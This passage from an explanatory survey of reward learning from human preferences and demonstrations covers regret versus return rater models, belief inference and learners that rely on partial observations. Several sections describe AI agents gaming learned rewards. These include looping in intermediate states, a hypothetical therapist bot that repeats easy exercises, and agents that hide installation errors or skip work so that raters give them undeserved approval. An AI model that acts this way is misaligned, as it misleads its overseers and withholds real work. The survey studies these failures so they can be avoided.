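where β is the share of value in the mixture. Because the task never ends, V* here measures how much better it is to start from one state than from another, once the long-run average has been subtracted from every reward. With a 1% chance and the common state set at 0, the intermediate state has a value of 18.6 and the goal has 19.8. The intermediate state has a low reward but almost as much value as the goal, so even a small β raises its reward a lot. Giving it 1 instead of −1 corresponds to a β of about 0.10. In this example, any share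 above about 6% makes the planner stay there, and with a chance of 1/15 the threshold is about 13%.

Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share of value, however small, the planner ends up with the worst average if M is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. The theorem covers only this three-state example, but they expect the same failure in larger environments where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some states with poor rewards but good prospects are easy to revisit.

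The arcade game Montezuma's Revenge fits that description. The player must climb a ladder to get a key and finish the level, after which no more reward is available. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and others, an agent trained on a reward learned from people stopped at the top rung and stayed there. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in the conference version of their paper, note that a video shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs. This suggests that the learned reward may have been partly value, although one recording can't show how much.

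Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment starts by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, and builds up to longer periods. A reward learned from comparisons of transcripts might give credit for each short success. Since a cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, the therapist would collect the most reward by repeating the first exercise indefinitely. A provider would probably notice and correct this, but Marklund and colleagues worry that the next intermediate goal would then cause the same problem.

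### The same comparisons can fit both

Exact advantages would work as rewards in the three-state example. In the 1% version, moving on from the intermediate state has an advantage of 0 and staying has one of −1.19. A planner that uses advantages as rewards therefore moves on, while one that uses values as rewards stays.

Raters' comparisons may not reveal which of the two the learner has. Suppose raters compare two one-step clips that both start in the intermediate state. The agent moves on in one and stays in the other. Moving on scores 1.19 higher under both the regret model and the bootstrapped return model, which adds the value of the last state to the partial return. When the results of actions are certain, a clip's scores under the two models differ only by the value of its starting state. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that this value cancels when both clips start in the same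 state. Both models therefore predict that 77% of raters will prefer moving on.

A learner can therefore add any number, called the state's offset, to the rewards for both actions in a state without changing its predictions for comparisons that start there. The table shows three sets of rewards for the intermediate state that all predict the same 77%. The first uses exact advantages throughout, the second adds an offset of 1.3 only in the intermediate state, and the third gives each step the value of the state it leads to.

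| Learned reward | Moving on | Staying | Apparent average, full cycle | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact advantage | 0 | −1.19 | 0 | Full cycle |
| Advantage plus 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.11 | 0.01 | Stay |
| Value of the next state | 19.81 | 18.63 | 0.38 | Stay |

An offset of about 1.2 is enough to change the planner's choice. Staying in the intermediate state is a one-step loop, so this is the same failure that Knox and colleagues found. The exact advantage avoids this failure only because its maximum over actions is the same in every state, and comparisons from a shared start can't establish that.

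The offset a learner ends up with depends partly on the kind of reward function it can represent. Marklund and colleagues consider a reward that depends only on the state. When two clips start in the same state, that state's reward cancels, so the rewards of the next states have to explain the whole preference. The learner can't choose a separate offset for each starting state, because a state's reward is the same wherever the agent came from. They prove that if the comparisons link all the states, directly or through a chain, the fitted reward equals the raters' values plus a single constant. When the reward contains only value, the planner stays in the intermediate state even when the chance of leaving the common state is 1/15. For longer segments, Marklund and colleagues expect a mixture of reward and value.

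Knox and colleagues' learner instead had a separate number for each state and action, and its segments started in random states. Raters who judge by regret are indifferent between a best action in one state and a best action in another, so comparisons across starting states require all best actions to have the same number. This determines each state's offset up to one constant shared by all states, and segments that continue past the end of an episode help to fix that constant at 0.

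This doesn't work if raters judge by bootstrapped return. Given the same segments, the same flexible learner would then estimate the reward plus the value of the next state, a sum of 17.6 for staying in the intermediate state. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* concludes more generally that fitting a partial-return model to such choices doesn't usually produce a reward that matches the person's goals.

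Real raters seem to fall between the two models. In the weights fitted in the delivery-van study, the first state's value counted for only about half as much as the regret model predicts. If people judged the three-state world with those weights, the fitted reward would be about 6.6 per step for staying and 0.3 for the full cycle. Weights from one small map may not apply elsewhere, but they give no reason to assume that people's preferences will lead to a clean estimate of the advantage.

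### Reading a chatbot's reward as an advantage

Developers who train chatbots on preferences usually treat a whole response as one step. They fit a score to each response with the partial-return formula and train the model to score highly. This amounts to a discount factor of 0, because it ignores anything that comes after the response. Knox and colleagues find this hard to justify for a conversation with several turns. A clarifying question may be useless in itself but lead to a much better answer.

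"Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward" proposes that developers have been learning advantages without knowing it. If raters judge by regret, the score of a clarifying question already reflects the value of the better answer it makes possible. Choosing the response with the highest score is then correct for any discount factor. The paper applies this interpretation to the training of ChatGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2. The interpretation requires no change to the training code.

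The argument better explains what developers do, but as with DPO, the success of these systems isn't evidence for either interpretation. In a talk titled *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox describes the claim that raters judge this way as a hypothesis.

The two readings lead to different methods when raters compare stretches of dialogue with several responses. Knox points out that with a discount factor of 0, the partial-return formula includes only the first response, while the regret formula adds up the advantages of all the responses.

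Offsets also matter when a developer adds up scores over several turns. Comparisons between responses to one prompt can't distinguish scores of 3 and 1 from scores of −1 and −3. This is harmless when the model only chooses between those responses. But if it is trained to maximise the total over a conversation, positive scores encourage it to keep the user talking, and negative scores encourage it to finish quickly.

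Developers who reward the separate steps of a task have seen similar behaviour. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent received one reward for good intermediate steps and another for the result. Late in training, the step reward continued to rise while the result reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a final result. Reducing the weight on the step reward to zero partway through training brought the average score on three types of task to 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 achieved by rewarding results alone.

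*Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to think without solving anything, because it was trained on the sum of its step rewards and thinking steps received higher rewards than other steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) found that models produced more and more steps when 40% of the reward came from the average score of the steps and 60% from a verdict on the solution.

These step rewards came from judges or models that score individual steps, and nobody showed that they estimated values or advantages. The papers are therefore evidence that rewarding progress can discourage finishing, but not that human preferences caused this. The bias can also favour fewer steps. In another version of the training in *Stop Summation*, the researchers subtracted the average step reward of the other responses from every step. Between two responses with the same total reward, this penalised the one with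 more steps, and the model learned to write its whole solution as one very long step.

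## Can a person's goals be separated from their beliefs about the world?

A person who judges behaviour by its outcome has to predict that outcome, and may predict it wrongly. Regret models don't account for these errors, because the learner computes optimal advantages from its own model of the environment and assumes that the rater used the same model.

Suppose a robot stands in the second cell of a seven-cell corridor, with a treasure in the seventh cell. Each step has a reward of −1 until the robot reaches the treasure, where it stays without further penalty. In one clip the robot takes one step left, to cell 1. In another it takes two steps right, to cell 4. The rater wrongly believes that the corridor wraps around, so that a robot leaving by the left end reappears at the treasure. The rater therefore thinks the left clip leads to the treasure in two steps in total and the right clip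 in five. The scores are −2 and −5, so the rater prefers the left clip with probability 95%. With the correct map, the left clip would need seven steps, and the same rater would prefer the right clip with probability 88%.

Marklund and Van Roy use a grid like this one in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* to show how a regret learner goes wrong. The learner's model correctly places a wall at the left end, and the learner can change only the reward. To fit the rater's choices, it must make the left end worth 5 more, relative to cell 4, than the real walk from there justifies. It then sends the robot to the wall. A partial-return learner also mispredicts the rater's choices, since it predicts that 73% of raters will prefer the left clip, which is shorter, whatever they believe about the wall.

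### Fitting the rater's forecasts along with the reward

The bootstrapped return model gives the rater's beliefs a place of their own. The score of a clip is

score = sum of r over the clip + V(last state)

where V is the rater's forecast of future reward, right or wrong. The learner fits r and V together by maximum likelihood, either as two tables or as two outputs of a neural network. It doesn't need a transition model, and it doesn't check whether V would follow from r on any particular map.

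When two clips end in the same state, V cancels and the rater's preference depends only on the reward. Suppose the robot walks from cell 2 to cell 4 in both clips but pauses on the way in one of them. The rewards sum to −2 for the direct walk and −3 for the walk with the pause, so a rater prefers the direct walk with probability 73%, whether or not they think the corridor wraps. If the clips instead have equal rewards but end in different states, the preference depends only on the rater's forecast, V. For example, this rater prefers a clip of the robot stepping left to one of it stepping right with probability 88%, and the learner can attribute that preference to V. The learner can then ignore the forecast and plan with the reward and its own correct map.

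Whether a person's goals can be separated from their beliefs depends on which clips they compare. One-step clips are not enough when each action has a certain result. A learner could add 5 to the forecast for cell 1, subtract 5 from the reward of every step that ends there, and predict the same choices. Longer clips rule this out because some of them pass through cell 1 without ending there.

Another ambiguity remains when the two clips in every pair start from the same state. The learner can apply potential shaping to the reward and subtract the potential from V. This changes each clip's score only by the potential of its first state, which cancels when the two clips are compared. Developers who compare responses to the same prompt collect only such pairs.

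### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy support the model with two axioms about what the rater wants. One is that some reward function describes the rater's preferences between endless futures, including uncertain ones. The rater prefers the future with the higher average reward per step or, when averages are equal, the one with the higher relative total.

The other axiom connects those preferences to clips. It requires the rater to imagine what follows every clip using the same policy and the same transition model. The rater prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the endless future that starts with it and continues as they imagine. The transition model can be false, but the rater must expect the long run to look the same wherever a clip ends. This excludes a rater who thinks one of the clips leaves the robot in a pit forever.

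Under these axioms, some pair of r and V reproduces the rater's preferences between clips, and in any such pair, r correctly describes what the rater wants from endless futures. The proof shows that the preferences determine r up to its scale and an added constant. Suppose two rewards both fit the preferences and are scaled so that the best step counts as 1 and the worst as 0, but another step counts as 0.7 under the first reward and 0.5 under the second. Under the first reward, the rater would prefer a very long clip that repeats this step to an equally long clip, ending in the same state, in which 60% of the steps are the best kind and 40% the worst. Under the second, the rater would prefer the mixture, so the two rewards can't both fit.

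That argument uses clips of unlimited length and any sequence of steps, even one where the robot jumps across the grid. Under the Boltzmann choice rule, much shorter clips can be enough, because choice frequencies also show how large the differences are.

The added constant reflects the rater's beliefs, because it depends on the average reward they expect. It matters only in tasks that can end, such as the van's deliveries, so the theorem doesn't apply to those tasks without some way to fix the constant.

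### How well it works, and for which raters

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated raters. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, but one believed that the grid wraps around, so it valued every corner highly. The learner recovered the shared reward from either rater's choices between three-step clips. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the lowest reward is 0 and the highest is 1.

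That is 600 comparisons per cell, from raters who followed the model exactly. The researchers had made the task harder by removing pairs of clips with the same last state. Learning was faster when they used only pairs with the same last state. It was much slower when they multiplied the rater's forecasts by 2, 4 or 8, because large forecasts make the small differences in reward hard to detect. An engineer who can choose the clips should therefore include many pairs that end in the same state.

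They also worked out what each type of learner would recover from unlimited choices by raters who follow a different model. In the table, "yes" means the learned reward reflects what the rater wants, at least in the environment at hand, and "no" means it may not.

| How raters choose | Partial-return learner | Regret learner | Bootstrapped-return learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
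| Regret, with true beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped learner can handle partial return by setting V to zero everywhere. It can handle regret with true beliefs by also using the advantages as rewards. This approach fails when the rater's beliefs are false. In the corridor, the mistaken rater sees no loss in stepping left from cell 1, so that step gets a reward of 0, the highest available. A planner with the correct map will therefore push the robot against the wall forever.

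The partial-return learner has a less obvious problem in the bottom row, because its answer depends on the mix of clips. If an action with the lower reward often appears in clips with promising endings, the learner may rank it above a better one. It has then credited the action with the value of those endings, a mistake whose consequences Marklund and colleagues studied.

It therefore matters which row describes real people, and in the delivery-van study they fell between regret and bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the first state, which would cover regret as well. However, a free term can absorb the first state's potential, so the learner could no longer tell a reward from its shaped versions, even with clips that start in different states.

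They would also like to relax the assumptions that the rater's reward depends on states the learner observes and that the rater's beliefs stay fixed. The second assumption is doubtful even in the corridor, since a clip of the robot bumping into the left wall would teach most people that the corridor doesn't wrap.

### Demonstrators who are mistaken or tempted

Raters who compare clips see outcomes, so their choices give some information about whether those outcomes are good. Demonstrators provide only actions, and every action depends on what they expected to happen, so the learner has to infer both their beliefs and their goals from the same actions.

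In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) inferred goals and beliefs together, using Bayesian inference over a space of possible people. Each possible person has a reward function, beliefs about which places are open, a level of noise in their choices, and possibly a tendency to overvalue rewards that are close in time. This tendency is modelled as hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means a more impatient person. Suppose k = 1, doughnuts are worth 6, and a vegetarian meal at a café is worth 10. A walker will pass the doughnut shop in three steps and reach the café in five. At the start, the doughnuts count for 6/4 = 1.5 and the meal for 10/6 = 1.67, so the walker sets off for the café. At the shop door, the doughnuts count for 6 and the meal for 10/3 = 3.33, so the walker goes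 in. A "naive" walker doesn't foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" one does and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

If the same long route passes a closed noodle shop, the walker may instead have taken it because they wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. Both explanations remain possible, but the value inferred for noodles depends on what the walker believed. Noodles must be worth a lot to the walker if they thought the shop was open, but could be worth any amount if they didn't.

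In one test, the walker ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. A model without temptation infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points, so they may have been evenly split. Evans and colleagues use human judgments as the standard because the walker is fictional and has no preference to recover. The match shows that the model's inference is uncertain where people are unsure, which is useful, but it doesn't show that either is right. In another experiment, 71 people wrote explanations of a single trip, and the model's three most plausible explanations were the same as theirs, with false beliefs and plain preferences ahead of temptation.

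A learner can reduce this ambiguity by first watching the person pursue a goal it already knows. Suppose the prize at the end of the path is known to be worth 4, and the demonstrator takes the path rather than the coin 73% of the time. The path must be worth 2 to them, so they believe it works half the time. Someone then replaces the prize with one of unknown value, and the demonstrator takes the path 88% of the time. The path is now worth 3 to them, so the new prize is worth 6.

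In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) turned this into a general method. They use the soft Bellman equation in the same way as the economists' constrained optimisation, but the rewards are known and the transition model is unknown. The learner searches for the beliefs under which the person's actions would have been close to optimal, then uses those beliefs to infer rewards in new tasks.

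One known task is too few to identify a person's beliefs, because actions toward a single target are consistent with a belief that every action leads straight to it. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, and sometimes also assume that the person expects each button to have the effect of one of the real buttons. They simulated a user on a seven-by-seven grid who had the buttons mixed up, for example pressing "left" when "left" really moves down. Assuming that the user knew the real controls made it impossible to recover the reward in this test, while inferring the user's beliefs first succeeded. Inferring both together, with no known tasks, did better than chance but much worse than inferring the beliefs first.

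They also studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The beliefs that best fit their play described a game that ran slower than the real one. A computer then replaced each key press with the action whose real effect came closest to what the player seemed to expect. Players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

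This is good evidence that the assistance helps, but weaker evidence that the inferred beliefs are correct. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help any player. Slow reactions could produce the same clumsy flying as a false belief about speed. And the goal was known throughout, so the study didn't test whether rewards can be inferred from real people's behavior.

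### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

Besides speeding up learning, known tasks provide the kind of assumption needed to infer what a person wants from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without some assumption of this sort, behaviour cannot rule out any possibility for what the person wants. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes the person's beliefs, biases and skill. The learner sees only the policy, and for every reward function, some planner produces that policy.

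Three of the possible explanations are especially crude:

- The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they happen to do and considers only the immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they do and always picks the action with the lowest reward.

All of these explanations of the person's behavior predict every action perfectly in every situation, so watching the person in more environments doesn't help the learner choose between them. It does help resolve the ambiguity caused by potential shaping when the learner knows how the person plans.

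When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the reward and the planner. Any explanation that fits can be run to produce the policy, and a few extra lines turn the policy into one of the crude explanations. The crude explanations are therefore never much longer than the shortest one that fits. A small change to the correct explanation can also reverse the person's goals. If the program negates the reward and the planner negates it again, the program is barely longer and predicts the same behaviour, but a system that relies on it will pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

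Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a human being is much longer than the crude ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. They support this by pointing to the variety of human biases and to disagreement between cultures about what is rational. The argument against relying on simplicity does not depend on this conjecture, because the reversed explanation is about as simple as the correct one. The argument does depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest.

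Beliefs alone can produce such a reversal. In one of their examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want the exact opposite, to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be relying on his confidence, which suggests that he has the cards. We would normally find out which goal she has by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but that works only if we assume she acts sensibly on what she knows.

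### Trying to learn the planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a learner has to assume in practice. Their learner represents the planner as a neural network and infers it from behaviour. They assumed that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This alone still allows the reversed explanation, so they also assumed either that the learner knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In the second case, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

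The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and some were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. Including an optimal demonstrator, there were six types, each with a noisier version, for a total of twelve. The table shows how much of the possible reward a robot obtains if it plans perfectly with the inferred reward, and how often the learner predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved.

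| Learner | Reward obtained, optimal demonstrator | Reward obtained, average of all twelve | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumed in advance | 98.1% | 71.9% | 25.7% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 86.9% | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned planner, starting near optimal | 88.5% | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, neither assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

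The bottom row fits the impossibility argument closely. Without either assumption, the learner predicts actions best but recovers almost nothing of the reward. The 2.6% figure is the same for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the network learned to reproduce the behaviour while the reward stayed near its starting point. The learner in the top row recovers the reward best when the demonstrator is optimal but predicts actions worst, partly because several actions are often equally good. A developer who checks a learned reward only by how well it predicts people's actions could therefore choose the worst reward.

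Shah and colleagues conclude that the gain from learning biases is much smaller than the loss from using an inexact neural planner. Their results support this for an optimal demonstrator and for most of the biased demonstrators without added noise. It doesn't hold on average, because the exact planner got only 8.7% from a noisy demonstrator whose randomness it didn't account for. Better neural planners would improve the learned versions, but these would still need known rewards or near-optimal behaviour.

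The alignment theorem avoids the impossibility result by assuming most of the planner. Its axiom about clips requires that raters favour the clip whose imagined future they like better. Only this axiom rules out a rater who always picks the clip they like less, and whose rewards and forecasts have the opposite signs, since that rater would make the same choices. The theorem leaves one number unknown for each state, the forecast V, which the learner can cancel out by comparing clips with matching endings. Raters can be wrong about the future, but they have to add up the rewards in the clip correctly. Someone who remembers mainly the worst moment of a clip violates the axiom, though their choices might still look orderly.

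### People who are still finding out

In all of this work, the person's beliefs stay the same while the learning system observes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who is still discovering what they like or how to get it, such as a film viewer trying out genres. The system observes the person's choices but not the rewards the person experiences.

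Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe such a person in two ways. A "no-regret" person may make mistakes, but their average loss per step, compared with the best behaviour, shrinks toward zero. A "Boltzmann" person always chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using estimates of the action values that get closer to the truth. For each type, the researchers ask whether the average error of the system's inferences also shrinks toward zero. The answers are the same whether there is one state or many.

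| What the system should recover | No-regret person | Boltzmann person |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that earns nearly the best reward | Proved | Conjectured |
| The person's eventual choice probabilities | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The value of every action | Impossible | Proved |

For a no-regret person, the system can copy the person's last action in the same state. It then loses about as much as the person does, plus a small amount for the first visit to each state. In general, it can't recover more about the person's goals. If a viewer picks thrillers on the first evening and never watches anything else, comedies might be nearly as good or much worse, and the system can't tell which, however many evenings it observes.

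A Boltzmann person keeps trying every option, so the system can infer differences in value by counting choices and taking logarithms, as Hotz and Miller did. Suppose thrillers are worth 1 more than comedies, but the viewer thinks they are equal for the first 20 evenings before learning the difference. After 100 evenings, thrillers make up about 68% of the choices, and the system infers a difference of 0.78. After 1,000 evenings it infers 0.98, because the first 20 evenings are a much smaller share of the choices. If the person's total error grows with the square root of time, the system's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error still shrinks.

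This guarantee applies only after the person has tried every action, and it is weak when some actions are rare. With a single state, accurate values already imply good choices, so proving the conjectures for that case would mainly add a bound without those weaknesses. With many states, the system recovers action values rather than rewards, and the proof fixes the average action value in each state in advance. Recovering the rewards still requires an anchor and a transition model, as with the bus company.

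Both descriptions also assume that experience eventually corrects the person. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real people may never estimate values perfectly, whereas their Boltzmann person does in the long run. Someone who avoids the path because of the rumour about flooding may never learn that it is dry. If so, their choices will keep reflecting the rumour however long the system observes them.

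## What if the rater sees only part of what happened?

The rater in the corridor was wrong about the future but saw every step the robot took. Raters can also be wrong about what has already happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls a 2017 experiment in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared on video to be grasping it, and the raters approved. Chatbot users are in a similar position when they rate an answer without seeing the web pages or commands behind it.

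### Scoring what the rater thinks took place

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees observations, such as the lines of a log file, instead of the states that produced them. From the observations o, the rater forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence of states s that might have occurred. The rater's score is the average return under that belief:

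score(o) = sum over state sequences s of B(s | o) × G(s)

where G(s) is the return of the sequence, the sum of its rewards. Raters then choose between two sets of observations by the Boltzmann rule. Their beliefs can be any probabilities, accurate or not.

Suppose an agent installs a program. Success is worth 5 and failure −5. The log normally shows the result, but some installers print nothing when they succeed, and the agent can also suppress error messages. A rater who sees an empty log thinks success is 80% likely, so the rater gives a score of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3. The agent can therefore raise its score from −5 to 3 by hiding a failure.

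A standard learner assumes that the rater saw everything. It has a record that the installation failed and that the agent suppressed the error, so it infers that the rater values this outcome at 3. Now suppose the agent can choose between two methods. The careful one succeeds 60% of the time and reports every result, for a true average reward of 1. The hasty one succeeds 20% of the time, reports its successes and hides its errors, for a true average of −3. Under the learned reward, the careful method still averages 1, but the hasty one averages 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4, so the agent will choose the hasty method.

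A more sceptical rater makes this less attractive. If the rater thinks an empty log means success only half the time, the log scores 0, and the two methods tie at 1. But hiding the careful method's failures would still raise its score, as long as the rater thinks an empty log has any chance of meaning success. The problem goes away if the rater knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about it. Such a rater would know that an empty log from the hasty method always means failure. Lang and colleagues prove that apparent and true returns then agree on average, but they call the case unrealistic.

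### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which the rater's score exceeds the true return, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Each is zero if the rater doesn't err in that direction. Lang and colleagues average each error over the sequences a policy produces and compare the policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best.

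A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a larger average overestimation error and a higher apparent return than the reference policy. It shows overjustification if it has a smaller average underestimation error but a lower true return than the reference policy. The hasty method shows deceptive inflation because its average overestimation error is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, compared with 0 for the careful method, and its apparent return is higher. The definition doesn't refer to intentions, so an agent can meet it without knowing that a rater exists.

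Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. If the student spends the whole hour going through last week's work in detail, the advisor is very well informed, but no time is left to plan the next step.

When each state always produces the same observation, a learner that ignores the rater's limited view can go wrong only through deceptive inflation or overjustification. A policy's apparent return minus its true return equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. If the learner prefers a worse policy because it looks better than the best one, this difference must be larger for the worse policy than for the best one. The worse policy must therefore have more overestimation (deceptive inflation), less underestimation (overjustification), or both.

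The paper's example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1 and CUDA another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent hides the error. Suppose the attempt succeeds half the time, and the rater thinks a log that stops after the driver is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt. If the agent leaves errors visible, trying to install CUDA gives an average total of 3.5, which the rater estimates correctly. Hiding errors lowers the average to 3 but raises the rater's estimate to 4.5, so the agent hides them. It would leave them visible only if the rater thought such a log was more than 83% likely to mean a hidden failure.

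If CUDA installs successfully less than a third of the time, the agent should stop after installing the driver. A learner that ignores the rater's limited view will never favour stopping, however suspicious the rater is, because a failed attempt with errors suppressed looks exactly like stopping, while a successful attempt still looks like a success.

In the example of overjustification, the agent has installed the programming language Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Installing NumPy earns a reward of 5, and a failed attempt earns −1. The default installer prints only errors, so a success produces no message. The agent can instead ask for a full log, but the rater would rather not read one, so the reward for a success drops to 4. The table shows average returns when the installation succeeds half the time, excluding the reward for Python. "Trust" is the probability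 the rater gives to NumPy having been installed after seeing no message about it.

| Agent's choice | True average | Apparent average, 10% trust | Apparent average, 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with a full log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Don't install | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

With 10% trust, the agent prints the full log to prove that it did the work. With 90% trust, it does nothing and gets credit for an installation it never tried. Quiet installation, the best choice, doesn't win at any level of trust, because doing nothing produces the same empty log without the risk of a visible error. (By the formal definitions, doing nothing at 90% trust counts as overjustification as well as deceptive inflation, which is odd for an agent that justifies nothing. The labels are looser than their names suggest.)

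Fitting a policy directly to the preferences leads to the same problems. Lang and colleagues point out that DPO, which does this, learns from the same choices and so favours the same behaviour.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides some evidence from real people, comparing how often they misjudged a language model's answers before and after it was trained on human feedback. On a question-answering task, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with a task-specific reward, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general one. On programming, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The training raised approval without necessarily making the answers more correct. This is what deceptive inflation would look like, although the raters lacked time or expertise more than access. The model of a rater who sees only part of what happened therefore fits them only if we treat whatever they couldn't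 check as unseen.

### What knowing the beliefs buys

A learner that knows the rater's beliefs can put them into the feedback model. It then has one equation for each observation. In the first example, comparisons between visible results give 5 for success and −5 for failure, once the learner has fixed the constant that comparisons always leave open. For the empty log, the equation is

0.8 × (return of a silent success) + 0.2 × (return of a hidden failure) = 3

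This has the right solution, but also many others.

| Silent success | Hidden failure | Score of an empty log |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 11 | 3 |

The first row is correct and gives the agent no reason to hide anything. The second is what a standard learner infers. In the third, a hidden failure is the best outcome. All three predict the same choices in every comparison. If the learner is told in advance that printing a message doesn't affect a result's value, it can rule out the last two rows, but that information doesn't come from the ratings.

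Lang and colleagues describe this leftover uncertainty using a vector G, which lists the returns of all possible state sequences, and a matrix **B**, which contains the rater's beliefs, with one row for each set of observations. The rater's scores are **B**G. Adding a vector G′ to G leaves every score unchanged exactly when **B**G′ = 0. In the example, G′ adds 1 to the return of a silent success and subtracts 4 from the return of a hidden failure, which changes the score of an empty log by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.

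There is a second condition on G′. Returns are sums of rewards for single states, so G′ must also be a sum of this kind. If Γ is the matrix that turns rewards into returns, the ambiguity is

ker **B** ∩ im Γ

the set of vectors that **B** sends to zero (its kernel) and that some reward function can produce (the image of Γ). The choices determine the return function, up to a constant, if and only if this set contains only zero. Unlike potential shaping, adding a vector from this set can change which behaviour is best.

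### When the ambiguity vanishes

The simplest remedy is to show the rater the same events in a different way. Suppose the display sometimes shows a warning icon instead of an empty log, and the rater then thinks success is 50% likely. The rater gives the icon a score of 0, which provides a second equation, and the only values that satisfy both equations are 5 and −5. The rater still can't see what happened in either case, but it is enough that the rater's estimate of the chance of success differs between the two displays and that the learner knows both estimates.

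The second condition on G′ can also remove the ambiguity. When NumPy doesn't appear in the log, the agent may have installed it quietly or stopped after Python, so the learner has one equation with two unknowns, the return of a quiet success and the return of stopping. It can work out the return of stopping from sequences the rater sees clearly, by comparing installing Python and then failing visibly with failing visibly at the start, which shows how much installing Python adds to the return. The equation then determines the return of a quiet success.

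The CUDA example stays ambiguous because the success message is the same whether or not the agent switched error messages off. The ratings therefore determine only an average of the values of those two kinds of success. Suppose both are worth 10 and the rater thinks they are equally likely. The learner could then fit the ratings by assigning 10.6 to a success with error messages off and 9.4 to an ordinary one. If half of all attempts succeed, an agent trained on these values will switch error messages off, even though the learner has correctly inferred that a hidden failure is worse than a visible one.

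Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters in four versions of the two examples. They gave the learner the raters' exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of sequences. A standard learner chose the wrong behaviour in all four versions. A learner that knew the raters' beliefs chose correctly in both NumPy versions and one of the two CUDA versions. They attribute the CUDA success to luck, because the ambiguity was still there. They also construct a case in which the raters' beliefs are modelled correctly, but a reward that fits the ratings leads to worse behaviour than ignoring the raters' limited view would.

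Random noise in what the rater sees can be less harmful than a consistent blind spot. Suppose the rater sees noisy versions of the states, with noise that can be removed statistically. If the rater also updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and rules nothing out in advance, the feedback gives enough information to determine the returns. The learner only needs to know how likely each observation was, not what the rater saw each time.

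All of this requires the learner to know the rater's beliefs, and it will know them only roughly at best. When the ambiguity vanishes, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. For example, a learner that assumes 75% instead of 80% will infer returns of 6 and −6 instead of 5 and −5. Getting a description of the beliefs in the first place is harder, because nobody who reads a log of thousands of lines forms a probability for every history that could have produced it.

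### What the person thinks in

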